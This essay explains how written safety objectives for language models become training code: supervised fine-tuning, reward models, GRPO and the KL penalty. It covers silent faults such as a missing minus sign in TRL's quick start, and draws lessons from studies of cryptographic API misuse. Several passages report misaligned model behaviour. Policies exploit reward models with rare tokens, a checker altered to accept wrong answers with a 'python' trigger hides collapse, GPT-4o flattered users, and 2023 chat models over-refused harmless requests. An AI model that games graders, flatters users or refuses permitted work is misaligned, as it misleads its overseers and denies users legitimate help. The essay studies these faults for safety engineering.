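# Designing machine-learning tools so that engineers cannot silently break safety objectives

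## How a safety objective becomes training code

Companies that train language models usually decide in ordinary words what a model should and should not do, such as answer questions helpfully, refuse to help with weapons, and avoid flattering people. A statement like this, made before anyone writes code, is a safety objective. It affects the model only after engineers turn it into data, numbers and program code, which a computer uses to adjust the model until some number rises or falls. The number that the code actually optimises is the implemented objective. If it differs from the safety objective and the program neither crashes nor prints a warning, the code contains a silent fault.

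Most engineers use a training library, a collection of ready-made functions for the common steps, rather than write all of this code themselves. The library's design affects how easily a silent fault gets in and how soon somebody notices it. One widely used library is TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), which the company Hugging Face maintains.

### From a written rule to an updated model

A developer who wants a model to "be helpful, and refuse dangerous requests" starts by setting out the intended behaviour in a document. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts such documents among the few means of comparing a model's behaviour with its designers' intentions, but adds that outsiders do not know how much effort a developer puts into making the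 model follow them. Before any software library is involved, somebody must decide what the words mean, for instance whether a question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas is dangerous or merely prudent.

Then comes supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. A language model fresh from its first training on web text simply continues whatever text it receives, so a question about the capital of France may produce further questions about capitals. The engineer therefore collects sample conversations in which ordinary requests get good answers and dangerous ones get a refusal. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 needed roughly ten thousand of these, and the later open model Tülu 3 about a million. Write x for the prompt and y for the reply, made up of tokens (word fragments) y₁, y₂ and so on. The trainer then minimises

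$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the policy, which is the model under training treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. L is the loss, the number that the optimiser is designed to reduce. It falls as the sample replies become more probable.

Two library components shape this step. A chat template is a small program that turns a list of messages into one string of tokens, with markers for each speaker. A loss mask determines which of those tokens count toward the loss. Engineers normally exclude the prompt so that the model learns to write replies rather than predict users' questions. In a conversation with several turns, they can count every assistant reply or only the last one. If an early reply contains dangerous information and only the last one is a refusal, counting every reply trains the model to give out such information as well as to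 refuse.

Imitation has a limit, because it is often hard to write the ideal answer and much easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. People read two replies to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. The engineer uses these pairs to train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score r. Its loss is

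$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that a difference in scores becomes a probability that a person would choose the first reply. In code this is one line with one subtraction. The component that matters more is the data loader that fills the two slots. An engineer who fills them the wrong way round gets a reward model that scores help with dangerous requests above refusals, and the loss falls just as it should.

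The grader, meaning whatever reads an output and returns its reward, can be a trained reward model, a second language model with a written scoring instruction, or an ordinary function that checks an answer. According to *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation page for one of the training methods in its TRL library, a custom reward function receives the prompts, the model's completions and all the other columns of the dataset, and must return a list of plain numbers, one per completion. If the engineer supplies several functions, the trainer adds up their results, applying any weights the engineer has set. The scores from a helpfulness grader and a refusal grader are thus combined into one number, and the weights determine how much helpfulness can make up for a dangerous answer.

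Small mismatches are easy to make at this step. In April 2025, the same page included an example with a mathematics grader and a coding grader. The sample dataset labels its programming tasks "code", but the coding grader checks for "coding", so neither grader scores those tasks. The trainer ignores missing scores by design, so that each grader can skip tasks meant for another.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward to change the policy. An episode here is usually one prompt and one completion. The method on that page, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several completions for each prompt and calculates each completion's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a dangerous request gets two refusals with reward 1 and two harmful answers with reward 0. The average is 0.5, so the refusals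 have a positive advantage and the harmful answers a negative one of the same size. The trainer multiplies each advantage by a term for the probability of the completion's tokens, then negates the result to get a loss, because optimisers minimise and the aim is to maximise reward. The library computes the loss's gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and the optimiser takes a small step that makes refusals a little more probable. The engineer's choices include the size of the step, the number of completions per prompt and the strength of the penalty described next. After many thousands of steps, the engineer saves the updated model and evaluates it.

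### The standard objective

A policy that does nothing but raise a learned reward tends to drift into strange text. Most RLHF code therefore keeps a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, and charges the policy for moving away from it. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

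Training maximizes the expected reward, over prompts x from the dataset D and completions y from the policy, minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the reference model. The divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own outputs, and libraries estimate it from samples. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. The second term, including β, is called the KL penalty.

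Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem, a policy that gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). This shifts the reference model toward outputs with higher reward, and a smaller β shifts it further. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 10% of the time and complies otherwise, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With β = 1, the best policy refuses about 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, it refuses more than 99.9% of the time.

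A bug once flipped the sign of the reward while OpenAI's researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2. In this example, the same bug would reduce refusals to about 4% with β = 1 and to about five in a million with β = 0.1. A strong penalty limits the effect of any reward, so it gives some protection against faults but weakens training when the reward is correct.

### Bad objective, exploited grader, silent fault

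A trained model can miss its designers' aim for three quite different reasons, and better libraries help mainly with one of them.

The objective may be a bad one. If labellers had to mark every request about killing as dangerous, code that implemented this rule perfectly would produce a model that declines to explain how to stop a program on a Linux computer, because the usual command for that is "kill". Some chat models of 2023 did behave this way. Lambert discusses Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and thinks it inaccurate to blame the training method. He points to how the developers balanced safety against other abilities in their data guidelines, and to deployment settings such as the instructions placed before each conversation. A library that implemented those guidelines faithfully would have reproduced the refusals too.

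Training can also exploit a grader, even when the objective is reasonable and the grader ranks ordinary answers well, by finding unusual outputs that score highly for no good reason. In one of Lambert's examples, a model repeats rare tokens that happen to raise the reward model's score. He also describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert regards some of this exploitation as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. If he is right, no interface can remove it entirely, though a tool can make it easier to see.

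In a silent fault, the code optimises something other than what its author chose. The quick-start example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation for TRL version 0.14.0 contained a small one. A comment describes a reward for completions "close to 20 characters", but the function beneath it returns `abs(20 - len(completion))`, the distance from 20. A completion of exactly 20 characters earns 0, the lowest possible reward, and one of 220 characters earns 200. Anyone who ran the example was training a model to write long completions, up to the default limit of 256 tokens. The program would run normally, and the reward curve would rise.

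Hugging Face's GRPO quick start left a minus sign out of its reward function. In a thread on the company's forum, *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*, a reader asked what they were missing. Someone else had already reported the error, and Hugging Face had added the minus sign by April 2025. Nothing was at stake in this case, but a reward for harmlessness is also a function that returns numbers, and the same one-character error would reverse it too.

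This discussion covers only silent faults, and their boundaries are not sharp. One of the example graders on the Hugging Face page compares the model's final answer with the correct one as text, so an answer of 0.5 earns nothing if the dataset has 1/2. That is a silent fault if the designer meant "reward correct answers", but if the designer meant "reward answers in exactly this form", the code works and the objective is perhaps a poor one. The flattery that users met in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o is hard to classify for another reason. Lambert notes that human comparisons can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. This is partly a matter of what developers asked for and partly a flaw in the measure. A workable test is to show the designers what the code computes. If they say they never asked for that, the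 fault is in the code. The test requires a written statement of what they intended, which is one practical reason for writing the objective down first.

### Who uses a training library, and why its design matters

The user of a training library is the researcher, company engineer or hobbyist who calls it, not the person who later talks to the model. According to a Hugging Face course, a user training a model with GRPO only has to supply a dataset of prompts, write a reward function, fill in a configuration and start the trainer. The library's code does everything else, and most users will never read it.

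The TRL library is widely used. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that it includes more than 75 training methods and powers production systems. The company also reports 3 million downloads a month and more than 130,000 public models trained with TRL. Other popular tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, build directly on it. The largest AI companies may well use private code instead, so these figures do not show how the most capable models are trained.

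A guideline such as "check the sign of the reward before a long run" works when somebody remembers it and has time to follow it. A check built into the trainer runs every time, even for people who have never heard of the guideline. This is the main argument for putting safety into tools, though a tool's mistakes and debatable choices also reach everyone who uses it.

The strength of the KL penalty in TRL is one of the debatable choices. Its coefficient, β, defaulted to 0.04 in version 0.14.0. In the documentation of June 2026, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives a default of 0.0, which switches the penalty off. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists the same default and notes that no reference model is loaded. Hugging Face states the change openly and explains that several studies found the penalty unnecessary for training with GRPO. Much of that work concerns reasoning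 tasks with checkable answers. According to Lambert, most developers still use the penalty when the reward is a learned model of human preferences, and researchers watch the KL divergence during training because a very large value can point to a bug.

When β is zero, TRL does not log the KL divergence from the reference policy. The page's introduction still describes the method as keeping the model close to that policy, and the note that β now defaults to zero comes further down. A user who reads only the introduction and leaves β at its default will train without the penalty and without the measurement that might have shown it was missing.

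## Why a broken objective raises no error

Engineers notice most programming errors because the program stops. A program that tries to add a word to a number crashes, and the error message gives the line. A wrong reward does not cause a crash, because it is still a number that the trainer can use. Engineers then have to rely on the training curves, mainly the loss and the average reward, and on the finished model's test scores. All of these can look normal while the code optimises something that nobody wanted.

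### Why the usual curves look normal

Training code usually stores a reward as a floating-point number, such as 0.8. The number does not show whether it measures harmlessness or harm, or whether a higher value is better.

In the earlier example of two refusals and two harmful answers to a dangerous request, GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of +1 and each harmful answer −1. A bug that swaps the rewards also swaps these signs, so the gradient at the first step has the same size as with correct code but points the opposite way. The optimiser then makes harmful answers more probable. Because the bug rewards these answers, the average reward rises from 0.5 towards 1, just as it would in a correct run.

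Graders that are only partly wrong are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. For a grader that returns 0 or 1, they write ρ⁺ for the share of bad answers that it accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of good answers that it rejects. If r* is the reward the designers intended and the errors are otherwise random, the average reward that reaches the trainer is

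$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant term ρ⁺ from the expected reward and leaves the factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the grader's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ is its false-negative rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that reverses every verdict. In theory, a model still learns the intended behaviour when J is between 0 and 1, only more slowly, and moves away from it when J is below 0.

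In one experiment from the review, researchers trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J about 0.2. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. An engineer who saw only the 72.02% would have little reason to search for a bug. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

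Chance makes small drops in performance hard to interpret. Training uses random numbers, for instance to sample the model's outputs, and the seed that generates them can greatly affect the result. One developer surveyed for *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati et al., 2021) complained that "performance may greatly vary from one seed to another". A model that ends up a few points worse than expected may have a bug, a poor setting or an unlucky seed, and few teams have the budget to repeat a large run often enough to find out which.

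The faulty code often also produces the number that engineers would check to find the fault. The average reward in the log comes from the same function as the training reward, so a mistake in that function changes both. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test in which researchers altered a checker of arithmetic answers to accept wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". The model trained with the correct checker solved 85.6% of problems at the first attempt, while the one trained with the altered checker solved 0.6%. This drop could not be seen in the training reward, which counted wrong answers with the trigger as correct, and was found only by using a separate, correct checker.

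### What studies of faults have counted

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) sorts 375 faults specific to deep learning into 92 types. The researchers found 149 of them by reading 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum questions about three popular frameworks. The other 226 came from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners.

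The written records and the interviews revealed different faults. Tensors (arrays of numbers) with the wrong shape came up 21 times in the records and 5 times in the interviews, while wrong labels in the training data came up once in the records and 12 times in the interviews. The interviews contributed four times as many faults in the training process as the records. The researchers expected this, because people cannot usually solve such problems by asking on a forum. A likely reason is that a wrong shape often stops the program with an error message that the programmer can paste into a question, while a wrong label produces no message. If so, public bug records underrepresent the faults that matter most for a safety objective.

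In a follow-up survey of 21 developers, 65% had encountered a wrong loss function, meaning either a bad choice of loss or a mistake in calculating it, and most of those rated the problem as major or critical. But such faults are scarce in at least one collection that researchers use for testing. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorted a sample of 25 entries from the benchmark defect4ML into the same taxonomy, and only 2 concern the loss function.

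To classify faults in reinforcement learning programs, Nikanjam and colleagues examined 329 forum questions and 432 closed bug reports. They ended up with 27 faults of 11 types, such as an agent that never tries new actions or code that updates the wrong network. None of the 11 types is a wrong reward. Three of the 19 developers they surveyed mentioned how a task is set up, including its reward function, but the researchers did not consider this directly related to program faults. That is reasonable for the choice of a reward, which is a design decision. A missing minus sign that reverses the reward is a programming mistake, but the study also excluded ordinary programming mistakes, so its taxonomy leaves out reversed rewards however often they happen.

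*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. It examines bugs inside the Keras library, the part of Google's TensorFlow framework that most users work with. Three reviewers independently read 1,168 closed bug reports and kept 77 bugs that others had reproduced and that caused wrong behaviour without a crash, a freeze or an error message. About 30% were wrong calculations, and more than half of these had the highest of four impact levels, meaning they changed the model's results.

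One user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, but after the model was saved and reloaded, its accuracy was 50%. Another set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to zero, but the library kept changing the model's parameter. In a third case, training was correct but Keras displayed the wrong loss. It averaged the losses of two batches without weighting them by size, so it showed 9.5 when the true average was about 9.67.

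Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers, of whom 72.8% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that cause errors. One of them remarked, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". The study leaves out bugs that nobody noticed, because all 77 bugs it examined had been reported and fixed. Those 77 made up about 7% of the reports, but that share doesn't measure how common silent bugs are.

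### How much unpublished details can change

Code can also depart from a published method without containing any bug. The best-known case is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method from 2017 on which GRPO builds. Its main idea is clipping. Write ρ for an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

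With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a good action's probability by more than 20%, which is meant to keep each update small. Many researchers believed clipping was why Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) outperformed its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO).

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine further techniques in the standard PPO code, such as rescaling rewards and capping extreme ones, that the original paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. To measure their effect, they trained agents to control three simulated walking or hopping bodies and averaged each score over at least 80 agents.

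| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra techniques | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar techniques | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with extra techniques but no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the extra techniques improved PPO by 17% and TRPO by 21%, while PPO and TRPO differed by only about 2% when both had them. On Humanoid, TRPO with the techniques beat PPO. Clipping mattered less than most people had assumed. PPO without clipping was indistinguishable from the full method on Humanoid but scored 13% lower on Walker2d, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes too far in calling the two indistinguishable.

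These techniques are deliberate improvements, but they can change what a designer asked for. The standard code limits each reward to a fixed range, often from −10 to 10, so any two penalties beyond the limit become equal. If a designer sets the penalty for one accident at ten times the penalty for another, the agent may be trained with the same penalty for both. A reader of the published algorithm would not learn of this limit. Specialists also make ordinary mistakes in such code. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first implementation. According to the economics survey, later researchers listed 37 details that an engineer must get right to reproduce PPO's results on Atari video games.

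### When random rewards raise the score

Like a training curve, a test score can improve even when the reward is broken, although the reward function plays no part in the test. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO with several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for matching an incorrect answer by 24.1, and random rewards by 21.4. If a bug had replaced every reward with noise, the score would still have shown nearly three quarters of the expected gain.

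Gupta and Joshi report that other model families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2, improved little or got worse. Even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held after the model's release.

Researchers disagree about where the gains came from. Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes for rare tokens, so the model's common behaviors grow stronger. Qwen2.5-Math commonly reasoned in the style of program code, and on this account strengthening that behavior improved its answers.

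Wu and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced lasting gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues more broadly that such gains depend on the model already being good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

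The measurements may also be wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. If a paper understates a model's starting score, some of the reported gain is not real.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher score is weak evidence that the reward code works. A better test is to compare the run with one that uses random rewards. If both improve by similar amounts, the benchmark cannot show whether the reward had any effect. Gupta and Joshi recommend making this comparison, testing more than one model family, and using test problems newer than the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards for another purpose, to find out what a model already knows.

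These experiments mostly concern mathematics, so they do not establish that random rewards would also raise a model's safety scores. That seems plausible for a model that already refuses most dangerous requests, since anything that strengthens its common behaviors would also raise its refusal rate.

### The evaluation-blindness argument

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, treats problems like these as cases of a single one, in which a system fails while every measurement in use stays normal. Let s be the state of the system and 𝓜 the set of measurements M₁, M₂ and so on that its operators have in place. A failure is detectable if δ = 1, where

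$$\delta(s,\mathcal{M}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } M_i(s) \text{ lies outside its normal range} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If δ = 0, the operators are blind to the failure until they add a measurement, somebody reads the outputs, or the system does visible harm. Blindness depends on the measurements as well as the bug. A swapped reward does not show in the loss and reward curves, but anyone who reads twenty of the model's replies to dangerous requests will probably notice it. Bajaj calls a case incidental if some further measurement of the available signals would catch the failure, and structural if no such measurement would.

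Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert went off. The incidents concern systems already in use, such as a chatbot that invented legal citations, so the figure doesn't show how often faults in training go unnoticed. Many of the incidents come from court documents and regulators' files, where serious harm is over-represented. Five belong to a class that is silent by definition, and without them the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second person checked 20 of them and agreed with the class of failure every time, but this check did not cover whether the failures were silent.

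The paper gives four cases from training, and only one is a coding error. That error involved a ratio that Hugging Face's TRL library used to calculate the KL penalty, and a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published formula. The other three cases, which can all happen with correct code, are an exploited reward model, test questions that leaked into the training data, and a model whose outputs lost their variety. Bajaj states that loss and reward looked normal in runs with the TRL bug, but shows no curves from such runs and did not train a model with and without the bug, so how much harm it did is unknown.

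The paper classes the TRL bug as structural, which would mean that no check during training could have caught it. This is doubtful, because the paper also lists an audit of the ratio for each token as a way to detect the bug. The bug looks incidental by Bajaj's own definition, and a library could run that audit automatically.

### Five kinds of silent fault

Published taxonomies mostly sort faults by the part of the program that contains them, such as a layer or an optimiser. For a safety objective, it is more useful to sort faults by what they distort, because that determines which safeguard can help.

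| What the fault distorts | Example | Why training still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the reward | A missing minus sign, as in Hugging Face's GRPO quick start | The optimiser raises the wrong reward, so the reward curve climbs |
| The form of the objective | The code leaves out the KL penalty or calculates it wrongly | The formula still yields a loss that the optimiser can reduce |
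| The episode | The trainer treats an attempt that ran out of time as one that reached its natural end | Every single reward is correct, but the trainer assumes that nothing of value could have followed |
| The grader's input | The grader receives the model's chain of thought, although the developers wanted it to score only the answer | The grader returns a valid score for whatever text it receives |
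| The training text | The loss mask counts an early harmful reply as well as the final refusal | The model gets better at imitating the text, so the loss falls |

One mistake can belong to two groups. A faulty chat template, for instance, may change both the text the model imitates and the text the grader reads. The groups differ in how easily a person can find the fault. Reading some outputs next to their rewards will usually expose a reversed reward, but it will not expose a miscalculated KL penalty, because each output and each reward looks right and the error lies in how the code combines them.

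## What software engineering has measured about misuse

A program that encrypts data badly, much like a training run with a wrong reward, runs without errors. Its output looks like random characters whether or not an attacker could decrypt it. Security researchers have counted encryption mistakes in thousands of programs and tested in experiments whether a better library prevents them. Most of this work concerns the application programming interface (API), meaning the functions, settings and defaults through which one program uses another.

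### Rules for designers

Joshua Bloch, who designed parts of Java's standard library, lists "hard to misuse" among the traits of a good interface in his slides *How to Design a Good API and Why it Matters*. He also warns that designers get one chance to get a published interface right, because other people's code soon depends on it.

Meyers's central rule in *The Most Important Design Guideline?* (2004) is to "make interfaces easy to use correctly and hard to use incorrectly." He assumes that users are capable and conscientious, and concludes that their mistakes are usually the designer's fault. His example is a function that creates a date from three whole numbers. A caller can easily swap the day and the month, or pass −29 as a month. Meyers gives day, month and year separate types and offers only twelve ready-made month values. The compiler then rejects a swapped day and month before the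 program runs. He also lets callers give the three parts in several orders, because an interface that only blocks mistakes can become hard to use correctly.

Functional programmers call the same idea "make illegal states unrepresentable", a slogan from Yaron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street. Suppose a trainer has one setting that turns the KL penalty on or off and another for its strength β. A user can turn the penalty on and set β to zero, which is contradictory. If the only options are "no penalty" and "penalty with a positive β", the user cannot choose that combination.

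In the 1960s, the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo dealt with factory workers who sometimes left one of two small springs out of a switch. He had them put both springs in a dish before they started, so that a leftover spring would reveal the mistake at once, while it was still easy to correct. Shingo called such devices poka-yoke, or mistake-proofing, though the dish exposes the mistake rather than preventing it.

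Some mistakes need more protection than others, and designers have to weigh protection against speed and convenience. Rusty Russell (2008) proposed a scale for this purpose in *The Hard To Misuse Positive Score List*. Most of his examples come from the Linux kernel and C.

| Level | What protects the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody can get it wrong | An imaginary function that always does what the caller means |
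| 9 | The compiler rejects the mistake | A kernel macro stops compilation if a programmer writes a file permission as 644 instead of 0644 |
| 8 | The compiler warns about the mistake | The kernel's min and max macros trigger a warning when the two numbers have different types |
| 7 | The obvious use is probably correct | The usual way to end a program, `exit`, runs its clean-up steps, while `_exit` skips them and is harder to find |
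| 6 | The name explains the use | The first word of `try_module_get` is a reminder that the call can fail |
| 5 | Wrong use always fails when the code runs | An assertion stops a program that skips the required "open" call |
| 4 | Common convention leads to correct use | Arguments come in the order that C programmers expect |
| 3 | The documentation explains the correct use | Russell gives none, and thinks people read instructions only once they are in trouble |
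| 2 | The library's source code shows the correct use | A reader can find out which unit an argument uses |
| 1 | An old mailing-list thread explains the correct use | A quirk survives for historical reasons |

In an earlier post, *APIs* (2008), Russell compared making an API hard to misuse to putting a safety catch on a gun, and ranked it above making the API easy to use.

Most training code is in Python, which does not check types before a program runs unless the team adds a separate tool. An ordinary Python library therefore mostly cannot reach levels 9 and 8, and its best automatic protection is level 5, an error when the code runs. The change of TRL's default β to zero is at level 3. A later copy of the scale, *Rusty Russell's "Hard to Misuse" rules*, continues below level 1 to interfaces that users get wrong by following the documentation. The GRPO quick start, with its missing minus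 sign, was an example.

### Mistakes in published programs

The largest count of misuse comes from Android apps. The standard cipher AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a programmer must also choose a mode, which determines how the blocks combine. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts each block separately, so equal blocks produce equal output and an eavesdropper can see which parts of a message repeat. A developer who requested "AES" on Android without naming a mode got ECB, and the function's documentation did not mention this.

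Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store and wrote a program that traces how an app calls encryption functions. The program successfully analysed 11,748 apps that use these functions. Of these, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six rules, such as "do not use ECB" and "do not write the key into the program". In 5,656 apps, nearly half of those analysed, the developer had left out the encryption mode and received ECB by default, while only 2,000 apps specified ECB explicitly.

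The researchers also traced two years of changes to one password manager's published code. Its developer first used ECB, then switched to a better encryption mode but gave it a fixed starting value, and finally made that value random but used a generator unsuited to cryptography. The developer was clearly trying to improve the app, but no error message helped.

Egele and colleagues name three causes: interfaces that cannot enforce the conditions for safe use, poor defaults, and thin documentation. One of their remedies is to make every developer choose a mode by banning calls that leave it out.

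The 88% figure counts broken rules, and a broken rule does not always put anyone at risk. For example, one of Google's own Android libraries used a fixed starting value, but its stated purpose was only to obscure licence data. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) note in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that earlier studies reported misuse in 87% to 96% of apps without examining whether the findings were valid or severe. The share of apps with a serious weakness is probably lower. This affects the finding about defaults less, because that finding concerns where the use of ECB came from.

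A second study concerns secure internet connections. When an app connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate. The app must check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that it names the right server. Without the second check, an attacker with a valid certificate for another website can pose as the bank. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, found missing or broken checks in payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal, the Android app of Chase bank, and several cloud storage programs. The researchers confirmed each weakness by testing, but their list is not a random sample, so it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

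In most cases the security libraries were correct, and application developers had misunderstood their settings. Amazon's payment library for PHP used curl, a popular tool for transferring data. The curl option for checking the server's name has a correct value of 2. Amazon's developers set it to "true", which looks like the way to switch a check on, but PHP converted "true" to 1, which disabled the check. PayPal's developers introduced the same bug while fixing an older one.

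The curl documentation records how its maintainers dealt with this. Up to version 7.28.0, the value 1 was a kind of debugging option. From 7.28.1, trying to set it returned an error and left the option unchanged. Many programs ignore returned errors, but the safe default of 2 then stayed in force. Since 7.66.0, curl has treated 1 and 2 alike, so "true" now does what it appears to do. The 7.28.1 behaviour is a useful model for a refusal in a training library, because a user who overlooks the error still ends up with the safe setting. The 7.66.0 change was possible only because hardly anyone had a good reason to want the old behaviour.

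### Experiments with programmers

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) recruited 256 Python programmers through GitHub and randomly assigned each of them to one of five encryption libraries. They assigned the libraries at random because careful developers may choose better ones, so counts of bugs in published code cannot show that the interface caused them. The participants imagined they were writing an app for volunteers who record pollution and child labour in dangerous places. Some worked on symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data, and others on asymmetric encryption, which uses a pair of keys.

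The table compares the libraries on the symmetric tasks. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of success were twice those with PyCrypto, the most popular library. The second column of ratios covers only solutions that worked.

| Library | Designers aimed at ease of use | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.2 (not significant) |
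| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.7 (not significant) | 19 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.6 (not significant) | 11 |

All three libraries with simplified interfaces led to much more secure code. They reduce the number of choices, such as key size or encryption mode, that a programmer can get wrong. Keyczar did best on security but worst on functionality, with only 16 working solutions to the symmetric tasks, 12 of them secure. Acar and colleagues blamed poor documentation for much of the difficulty. Outside an experiment, a developer in this position would probably give up and install another library, losing the benefit of the secure design.

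The library cryptography.io has a simple upper layer of ready-made recipes and a lower layer, called "hazmat" (hazardous materials), that exposes every detail. The recipes covered only the symmetric tasks. On the asymmetric tasks, most of the library's advantage over PyCrypto disappeared, and the researchers suspect the lower layer was the reason. A safe layer that covers only common cases leaves people unprotected when they do something less common, as machine-learning researchers often do.

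In 78 of 396 working solutions (about 20%), the programmer believed that insecure code was secure. Neither years of Python experience nor earlier use of the same library made a clear difference to whether the code worked or was secure. Participants with a security background did somewhat better on security, but the difference could have been chance. Copying code from elsewhere roughly tripled the odds of a working solution, so the examples that people copy matter a lot.

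Most of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part in the experiment dropped out, and those with Keyczar or M2Crypto dropped out more often. The results therefore leave out many of the people who found these libraries hardest, but the differences in security are still large.

Programmers make such mistakes partly because they misjudge what a call does. Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, using functions with a "blindspot", a security consequence that is easy to overlook. An earlier experiment had tested 109 developers on 24 Java interfaces, and the new one tested 129 others on 22 Python interfaces. In both languages, developers reasoned less accurately about functions with blindspots, and the effect was stronger in Python.

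Replacing an interface breaks existing programs, so a less disruptive remedy is to keep it and add warnings. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) changed PyCrypto to print a message whenever a program used a weak cipher or mode. The message gave the file and line, the risk, a secure replacement to copy, and a way to turn the warning off. About half of the 53 developers in the analysis used this version, and the rest used the ordinary library.

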